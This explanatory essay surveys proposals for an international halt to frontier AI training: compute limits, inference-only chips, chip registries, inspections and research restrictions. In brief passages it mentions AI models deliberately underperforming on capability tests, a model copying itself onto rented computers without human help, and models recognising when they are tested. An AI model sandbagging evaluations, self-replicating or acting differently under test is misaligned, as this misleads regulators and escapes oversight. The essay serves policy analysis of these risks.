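*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which calls its scheme the Compute Pause Button, takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI work. Its main contribution is to organise them into a system a regulator could run. Governments would act on the hardware (for example, through chip licences), the supply chain (through a global registry of chips and identity checks on buyers) and the law (through export controls and production quotas). For each of these, someone has to write the rules, enforce them and verify compliance. The paper compares this to taxation, where a tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax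 from wages, and auditors look for evasion. Auditors would need a clear limit to identify violations, and a chip registry would invite false entries if nobody audited it.

The paper argues for a limit on computation over a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Computation can be counted, and a regulator can act before the model exists. The limit has to change as methods improve, so the paper suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to recalibrate it using broad capability tests. If a new model matched the previous best with a quarter of the computation, for example, the panel might cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level. Using tests to set the limit brings back some of their weaknesses, since a model that deliberately did badly could leave the limit too high. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because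 such tests are imprecise.

Plans set very different limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training, a thousand times MIRI's threshold, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running a model. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach that training limit. A company could not get around the limit by training a small model on a large one's answers, because Aguirre counts the computation for both. His halt would start with the US government asking every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop larger runs. The government would also urge other countries to do the same, and could lift the pause if they refused.

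A higher limit permits more useful work but leaves less time to respond to a violation. *AI Breakout Time* proposes setting the limit according to how long a cheat would need to get from there to a dangerous model. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Each new AI model speeds up work on the next, so getting from 80% of the way to dangerous capabilities to 100% takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A limit at 80% would therefore leave less than half the response time of a limit at 60%.

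### How a threshold wears out

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100 times the permitted computation, and methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, the model needs 100 ÷ g<sup>t</sup> times the limit. It fits under the limit once g<sup>t</sup> reaches 100, so:

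years until the margin is gone = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

The margin lasts 4.2 years if g is 3, and 1.1 years if g is 60. The table shows the same calculation for other margins.

| Computation a dangerous model needs now | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

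Making the limit ten times stricter gains about two years at the slow rate but less than seven months at the fast one. Slowing research gains more time. For a hundredfold margin to last ten years, methods could improve by no more than about 58% a year, far below even the lowest estimate of their current rate of improvement. This is why MIRI's design restricts research as well as training. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

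The estimates come from years when researchers could publish freely and test their ideas in ever larger experiments. A halt would prevent the largest experiments, so progress would probably slow somewhat even without a ban on research, though nobody knows by how much.

Governments can keep lowering the limit, but then they have to find smaller and smaller training runs. *Is a Pause Enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which authorities can no longer find or stop a run. If a dangerous model needs less computation than that, lowering the limit further won't stop anyone from training it. Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer chip.

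Developers can also make a small model more capable by using more computation when they run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations can show frontier-level capability if they try a problem many times, reason for longer or work in groups. For example, a model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 independent attempts. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer, but that is often easy in hacking and programming. A limit on training would not count the extra computation. Barnett replies that if this much inference makes a model dangerous, it may also require large clusters, which would already be monitored.

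### The hardwired pause

Barnett and colleagues outlined another approach, a moratorium on making new AI chips. They cited forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and argued that the hardware for the most dangerous systems might not exist yet. Rival states could confirm with satellite images and electricity records that a chip factory had shut down. But a complete moratorium would also stop companies from getting more chips to run the models they already have.

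In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carries in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models quickly but are impractical for training. As the new chips became available, owners would retire their older, training-capable ones. The pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve.

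Inference-only chips are possible because training requires operations that running a model does not. To answer a question, a chip passes data through weights that stay the same. In training, it must also work backwards from each error to calculate how much every weight contributed, change the weights, and share the changes with thousands of other chips. A designer can leave out what the chip needs for this, or build the weights in permanently. Neither a person nor an AI system could then use the chip to train the system's successor. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the chips could even be limited to approved models.

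The Toronto startup Taalas already makes a chip with built-in weights, the HC1, which contains a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody has published independent tests. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would take up about 125 of these chips. Chips with built-in weights become outdated when a better model appears, which limits demand, but Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause on new models would make them a better investment.

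Other inference chips offer weaker protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that inference-only chips were one to four years away, and warned that some existing inference chips could probably be used for training without much effort. Someone has already used Amazon's Inferentia this way. Even the HC1 has some memory for small sets of adjustable weights, which let customers fine-tune the model.

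Reinforcement learning also makes a halt harder to enforce, because the model's attempts at its training tasks are inference. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference scaling depend on whether companies use the extra computation to serve customers or to train models. A cheater could generate attempts on ordinary inference-only chips and update the weights on a smaller set of hidden training chips. If the inference chips had a model's weights built in, they could not run the updated model in the next round. The plan is therefore much stronger if new chips accept only approved models.

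### Existing chips and the length of the pause

Training-capable chips would remain in use for years while factories changed over, so states would have to find, register and monitor them. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, thinks most would be easy to find because they are expensive and their manufacture and sale leave records. Companies also report them to the tax authorities to reduce their tax bills. These records would be less useful for finding smuggled chips.

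Owners would then have to show that their chips were only running models, not training them. *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training?* lists methods that might prove this, but its author knows of no prototype good enough to slow training substantially. Fithian agrees that the tools need more work, but argues that frontier training uses so many chips that it would be very hard to disguise as something else. Training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

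The supply of new chips is also easier to control than most technologies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has the second-best type of machine but relies on foreign parts. If China or the United States refused to join, other countries could slow its progress but would struggle to stop it, so the paper covers only a pause that both want. Each country would pause only if it could verify the other's pause.

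Even a perfect ban on training chips would weaken over time as training methods improved. Suppose a dangerous model would need a million of today's chips for six months. If methods improved threefold a year, the same job would take about 17 chips after ten years. If they improved by only 50% a year, it would take about 17,000, which would still be hard to hide. The projected length of the pause therefore depends as much on slowing algorithmic research as on replacing hardware.

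Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that a pause might also fail without a complete enough count of existing chips, and that American or Chinese leaders might lose patience. They add that the developers of approved models could become monopolists, because nobody could train a better competitor, so governments would have to regulate their market power. To let some research continue, states could jointly run "scientific preserves", where researchers use training-capable chips for declared projects that others can inspect. The hardwired pause fills an important gap in MIRI's design by giving companies new hardware during a long halt, but it depends on chips that nobody has yet produced at scale or shown to resist misuse.

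### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's paper is mainly about what could make a halt impossible before governments want one. He groups these dangers by how hard they would be to reverse. For example, a government can change its mind about inspections, but it cannot undo the discovery of a better training method.

The spread of AI chips is one of the dangers that would be difficult to reverse. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres. But as companies sell more chips, smaller countries and buyers acquire more of them, and smugglers move others without records. A small share of the world's chips could be enough for a dangerous training run. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, so even serious talk of a halt could make one harder to enforce. Military data centres are particularly hard to inspect, because a country may refuse to let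 a rival inside even if it is complying with the halt.

Developers can also spread a training run across many clusters, each small enough to be legal. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or permit only smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or rely on intelligence agencies. But a skilled group might disguise its traffic, and stricter limits on clusters would affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

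Releasing the weights of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, since no agreement among governments could recover every copy. A model that could rent computers and copy itself without human help would be worse still. Barnett mentions a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

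A dangerous model could undermine trust even if its owner kept it private and later honestly deleted it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and in July OpenAI overlooked one version of its prototype's family even on its own systems. A state would face the harder task of convincing a suspicious rival that no copy remained anywhere.

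AI systems that can do AI research would also weaken a halt. Few people can advance the frontier, and a state would have trouble recruiting them secretly, so inspectors can keep track of leading researchers and interview them about their work, but they can't do this with thousands of copies of a model on a hidden server. Those copies could improve training methods through inference alone, which would raise g and use up the margin under the threshold faster. A halt would have to cover far more hardware if it began after AI had automated research.

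Barnett finds no clear warning before any of these points of no return, so he advises governments to prepare early. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They could also require companies to report their models' capabilities and their stocks of chips. These steps would also help with a slowdown, and none commits a government to a halt.

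### Lost benefits

A halt would delay whatever more powerful models might contribute to medicine, science and living standards. It is unclear how long the halt would last. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses preventing superintelligence for decades. Its page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that this essentially means stopping all AI research and development, because nobody knows where the danger begins. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, envisages a moratorium that lasts as long as necessary, even for centuries. The moratorium would allow some uses from the start, such as narrow AI systems for biology and medicine, and would allow more as people came to understand AI better.

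Permitted uses would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how large the danger is. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a ten-year halt would lead to 10 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. People who think the danger is real can easily accept that a halt would lower it by that much.

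Others reject the premise. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that three years after the 2023 pause letter, humans have not gone extinct and US unemployment is only 4.3%. This is evidence against predictions of a quick disaster, but weak evidence about models that don't exist yet. A stronger objection is that a halt may not reduce the risk at all, if researchers need more capable models to learn how to control them. The halt would then cause deaths and only postpone the danger.

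### Concentration of power

An agreement strong enough to stop secret training needs inspectors with access to private and military sites, control over the chip supply, and penalties for violators. Barnett thinks states might have to use military force in extreme cases. A government could turn these powers against political opponents, and a world body that held them might be impossible to remove. Some critics oppose even a successful halt because they consider permanent global tyranny a danger comparable to that of advanced AI.

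Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, takes this objection seriously, although he favours building the means to restrain AI. He writes in *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* that many versions of international restraint would tend to centralise AI development, especially if they allowed some safety research to continue, because someone would have to decide who could do it.

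Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. They reply that controlling dangerous models once they exist would require much more intrusive surveillance, and that an unchecked race could leave one company or government with overwhelming power. This argument is strongest for a halt that starts early and stays narrow. Monitoring a limited number of large data centres threatens ordinary people much less than monitoring every gaming computer, but a long halt might eventually require both if AI methods kept improving.

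### A rival's gain

A country that stops alone may lose its lead, though not immediately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. These figures describe a scenario, not measurements of the United States and China.

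An agreement depends on whether each country would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In Carlsmith's example, a country sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70, and extinction at 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
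|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 50 if it finishes first, 16 if it finishes second |

If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too. But if the rival holds back, the country gets 63 for holding back and only 50 for rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma that companies may face, because neither side wants to break an agreement it expects the other to keep.

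The result depends on how likely leaders think extinction is. If the country's leader put the chance at 5% in every case, rushing against a cautious rival would be worth 95 and holding back only 66.5. Inspections could not change this, because the leader would prefer to race even knowing exactly what the rival was doing. Persuading governments that the danger is real may therefore matter as much as building trust between them.

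Gan adds that an agreement can weaken even when neither country cheats. If computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, a country that starts training secretly can move faster each month. In the model, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. Each country has less time to respond, so both need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would have to last five years, nearly twice as long as the 31.8 months. A hardwired pause would remove the main cause of the problem because the number of training-capable chips would fall.

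### A sudden jump when the halt ends

The same growth could make the end of a halt dangerous. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. After a two-year pause, companies would have 16 times as much computing power and could advance four times as fast as they otherwise would have. After five years, they would have 1,024 times as much and could advance 32 times as fast. Carlsmith worries that society might not be ready for the stored-up progress, which researchers call an overhang.

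States could reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages, with a safety review before each increase. A hardwired pause would also help, because companies would have to build new training chips before resuming. But better training methods would still be available on the first day unless the agreement had restricted research. Companies that had waited ten years would also press for a quick restart. None of the plans specifies in detail what evidence of safety would be sufficient. Without such a standard, a halt might end for political reasons before the work it was meant to allow had succeeded, or continue long after it had.

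### Where the United States and China stand

Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. Trump responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by calling the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's summary. He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

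On 29 September, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

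Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day referred to the talks as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued Washington's use of the term. The two countries planned another exchange by November. The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked the other, but it does not restrict training in either country.

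*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes a frequent reason for pessimism about a halt, that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. It argues that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to get there first, and that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding such a race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and those sales could make a later halt harder by giving China more chips that can be used for training.

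Investment adds to the pressure to continue frontier training. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Amodei considers the more ambitious global agreements unlikely.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside AI companies could already make unapproved training runs very hard to hide, so the main obstacle would be a lack of political will. Talks could start smaller, with Barnett's suggestion that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Neither would have to stop training, and each could check the other's disclosures against what its own intelligence agencies already knew.

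Holliday thinks political attitudes could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. But the model behind an attack that serious might already be too dangerous to contain by halting training alone.

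## Checking that others have stopped

The United States and China are unlikely to halt frontier training unless each can tell whether the other has halted too. Checking this is called compliance verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under inspectors' control. (A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI.) Inspectors therefore have to find existing chips, keep track of new ones, make sure that known chips aren't doing forbidden training, and look for undeclared sites. If the agreement restricts research, as MIRI's draft treaty does, they have to check that too.

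Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for such agreements. The proposals focus on controlling known chips and cover tracking new ones or finding hidden ones in less detail.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at these companies could give each chip an identity number and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored data centre. States would stop production at any factory they couldn't track. Ansari thinks such a register needs more engineering but no new research. It would show how many chips each owner has and where they are, but not what they compute.

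Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million, about 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is up to ten times as many as Astra's training needed, though they are unlikely to be in one place. Investigators also have to find the buildings that house the chips. Epoch had located sites holding only 15% of the chips, but it had looked only for the largest sites.

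Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missing from a register. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

A location check could show whether a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. An owner can stop a chip from replying, but inspectors would then know which chip to ask about.

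### Showing that known chips are not training

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a set of controls that could work together:

1. Owners move their chips into declared data centres, where inspectors have continuing access to them.
2. Tamper-proof cameras show whether anyone removes chips or changes the connections between them.
3. Devices outside the chips measure their power use and network traffic. Features built into the chips may also record what they do.
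4. Owners declare what work the chips have done, and inspectors repeat some of it to see whether the results match.
5. If inspectors still can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner switches them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

The measurements help because training and inference usually look different from outside. In the main stage of training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large updates. When a company runs a model for customers, many copies work separately, and the load rises and falls with demand. Ansari reports that software using such measurements has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Reinforcement learning is easier to disguise because much of it consists of inference. The measurements also reveal how heavily an owner uses its chips, but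 not its model weights or its customers' questions.

Repeating some of the training gives stronger evidence. During a permitted training run, software regularly saves a copy of the weights and records its digital fingerprint. Inspectors later pick random intervals between saved copies, repeat the training for each one, and check that the result matches. If the records for 1% of the intervals were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The fingerprints don't reveal the weights, and the inspectors can repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust, so the owner doesn't have to give its model to a rival. Ansari judges that this method still needs research. The records also have to account for all of a chip's time, or an owner could report its permitted work honestly and leave out the rest.

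### Powering chips down

Checking whether a chip is running is much easier than checking what it is computing, because a chip that is off draws no power and gives off no heat. If all the chips are in controlled buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect a complete shutdown to remain reliable even if every subtler method left doubts.

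But a shutdown also stops permitted uses. A site with 100,000 chips, each earning $2 an hour, would lose $4.8 million a day, and its customers would lose access to their models. Better verification tools would let these sites keep running, which would make governments more willing to join an agreement.

Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risk for the US government, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States does not have the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped. That is a serious problem for chips that stay in use and for undeclared chips. But inspectors could confirm that declared chips are off with ordinary equipment, if China let them in. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

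### Secrets that inspections expose

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle the question, but they could also spy. The two sides could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

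War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* predicts the same trade-off with AI. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models. A rival could store the records and extract more from them later with better AI. The article recommends systems that separate the compliance result from all other data and let the inspected side see exactly what information leaves the site, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

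AI Frontiers describes a plan that would expose many more of the companies' secrets. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside frontier companies and could read, but not change, their code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. They could probably enforce even detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. They would see much more than Anthropic lets METR's embedded evaluators see, and a rival state would learn those secrets. The plan could start soon because it relies on monitoring systems that the companies already operate. Methods that protect secrets better generally need more development, so a government that wants a halt soon may have to reveal more.

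### Looking for hidden sites

If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for the chips that owners failed to declare when the agreement began. The difficulty of finding those chips depends mainly on the size of the site that holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | What is visible from outside | Data centres worldwide using at least as much power |
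|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, but acknowledge that this figure rests on a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

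Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but other methods need more help. Electricity companies could look for buildings with a large, steady demand, but this would also turn up cryptocurrency mines and cold stores, and a cheat can generate its own power. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is less useful, because the chips exchange their training updates inside the building.

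All the sizes in the table are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. A site that large would need a lot of equipment and many staff, any of whom might talk.

### How easily someone could hide a training run

Favaro and Clark warned in Anthropic's June essay that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the inputs to training have many other uses.

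The supporters of a hardwired pause are more optimistic. Fithian told Nautilus that any discussion of verification has to start with the size of the violation. His example is Astra's run on more than 100,000 chips, at a site larger than Central Park. He and his colleagues argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. But they accept that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer.

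Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the size of the training run. Favaro and Clark don't give a size, while Fithian is talking about a run that would advance the frontier. MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would prohibit much smaller runs, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 29 days. Satellites might easily miss a site of that size, and the run could be over before anyone investigated. So Anthropic's warning applies well to a strict limit, while Fithian's reply applies to a limit near today's frontier.

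A training run just above MIRI's limit might not produce a dangerous model, because the limit leaves a margin. But a government that discovered such a run might conclude that its rival was hiding more. A cheat could also use less computation by training an existing model further instead of starting again. MIRI's draft sets a limit ten times lower for that kind of training.

A cheat could hide a training run without hiding the building. A missile silo has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. War on the Rocks places AI data centres between the two because they are large and visible, like silos, but have many uses, like fermenters. A cheat with 100,000 chips might declare the site and claim that it was serving customers. Fithian and his colleagues doubt that anyone could keep up this pretence for the months a frontier run takes. That seems right if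 inspectors are on the site, but otherwise detection depends on tools that Fithian himself says are still in development.

### Breakout time

The size of a hidden cluster matters because it determines the breakout time, which is how long a cheat needs to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous model. As in the nuclear deal with Iran, the aim is to leave other states enough time to act. An agreement is safe against a cheat only if:

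breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

Suppose a dangerous model takes as much training as Astra, and a state hides 10,000 chips of the kind Astra used. Fithian estimates that Astra's training run took four to six months. That run used 100,000 chips, so the hidden cluster, with a tenth as many, would need 40 to 60 months to match it. Better training methods would shorten that time.

| Hidden chips | Today's methods | Methods 3 times better | Methods 10 times better |
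|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 to 6 months | 6 to 9 weeks | 12 to 18 days |
| 10,000 | 40 to 60 months | 13 to 20 months | 4 to 6 months |
| 1,000 | 33 to 50 years | 11 to 17 years | 3 to 5 years |

Now suppose that other states need 12 months to respond, including time to confirm the violation, make demands and impose sanctions. With today's methods, they would have 28 to 48 months to detect the cluster of 10,000 chips. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time would be 76% to 91%. With methods three times better, they would have only one to eight months, and their chance of finding it in time would fall to between 7% and 34%. With methods ten times better, even immediate detection would be too late.

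If methods improved threefold a year, the slowest estimate in Barnett's paper, they would be ten times better after about two years. A cheat who waited a year before starting would finish 25 to 32 months after the halt began, well before one who started immediately and kept using the old methods. An agreement that looks safe on its first day could therefore become unsafe within two years unless it also slowed research or removed chips from use.

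These figures are rough. Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s and used more power, so 10,000 of them would be easier to spot than a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A dangerous model might need much more training than Astra, or less if the cheat started from a stolen copy of Astra. Fithian's estimate may be wrong too. But the comparison shows why states would have to prepare their response in advance. Cutting the response time from 12 months to three gives inspectors nine more months to find the cluster, even if satellites don't improve.

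### Checking that research has stopped

To slow the improvement of training methods, states would have to restrict research and check that the restricted work had stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures but leaves open which research to ban. The table shows some of the most useful measures.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it can keep secret | Readiness |
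|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Projects that an insider knows about | Almost everything about honest companies | Easy to start |
| Interviewing researchers | Lies and inconsistencies | Work unrelated to the questions | Easy to start |
| AI review of companies' code | Forbidden research in the code | The code, if inspectors receive only the finding | Similar tools exist, but inspectors need proof that the AI saw everything and judged it properly |
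| Reviewing training on large clusters | New methods developed since the ban | The methods themselves, if software does the review | Needs development |
| Scanning what people and agents ask models to do | Use of AI for forbidden research | Ordinary conversations, if software does the scanning | Companies already scan for misuse, but proving full coverage to outsiders is hard |

At a company that accepts monitoring, these checks can cover a project from start to finish. Researchers register their plans, an AI system reviews the code they write, and inspectors check any large training run for new methods. Full-time auditors could work on site, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that the company's declared work can't explain. This is less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested, so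 Scher would treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not proof.

Reviewing large training runs can also expose secret research done elsewhere. A group might invent a better method on a few hidden chips but need a large declared cluster to use it, and the review would then reveal the method. The review wouldn't help if the group also had a large hidden cluster.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding undeclared projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It could also allow inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such an inspection anywhere in another member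 state, which cannot refuse. No member has used this right, so it is unclear how well it would work in a dispute between great powers.

A ban would deter many people even if inspectors missed some violations. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse the same powers to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research. That risk is much greater with monitoring software on researchers' computers than with rewards for whistleblowers.

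### When AI systems do the research

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do AI research. Today a secret project needs chips and people with the relevant skills, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands. If AI systems replaced those people, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model's weights, and far fewer people could report it.

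Research into new AI methods might not need many chips. Scher cites a study of two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of the models' innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. A secret project would therefore eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Researchers disagree about how much a lack of computing power would slow automated research, and no company has published enough to settle the question. If computing power is a severe bottleneck, controls on large clusters would slow the project considerably. Otherwise, AI systems on a few servers could find the tenfold improvement that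 cuts the time for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips from 40–60 months to 4–6.

States could try to keep capable models away from such projects. Scher suggests stronger security for weights, chips that run only approved models, and limits on training models to write code, for example by capping code at 5% of their training data. People would also object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But a limit on training data would not affect models that already exist, and Scher doubts that companies could protect their weights against a well-resourced state. Restrictions on which models a chip can run cover only the chips that inspectors control, as do scans for forbidden research.
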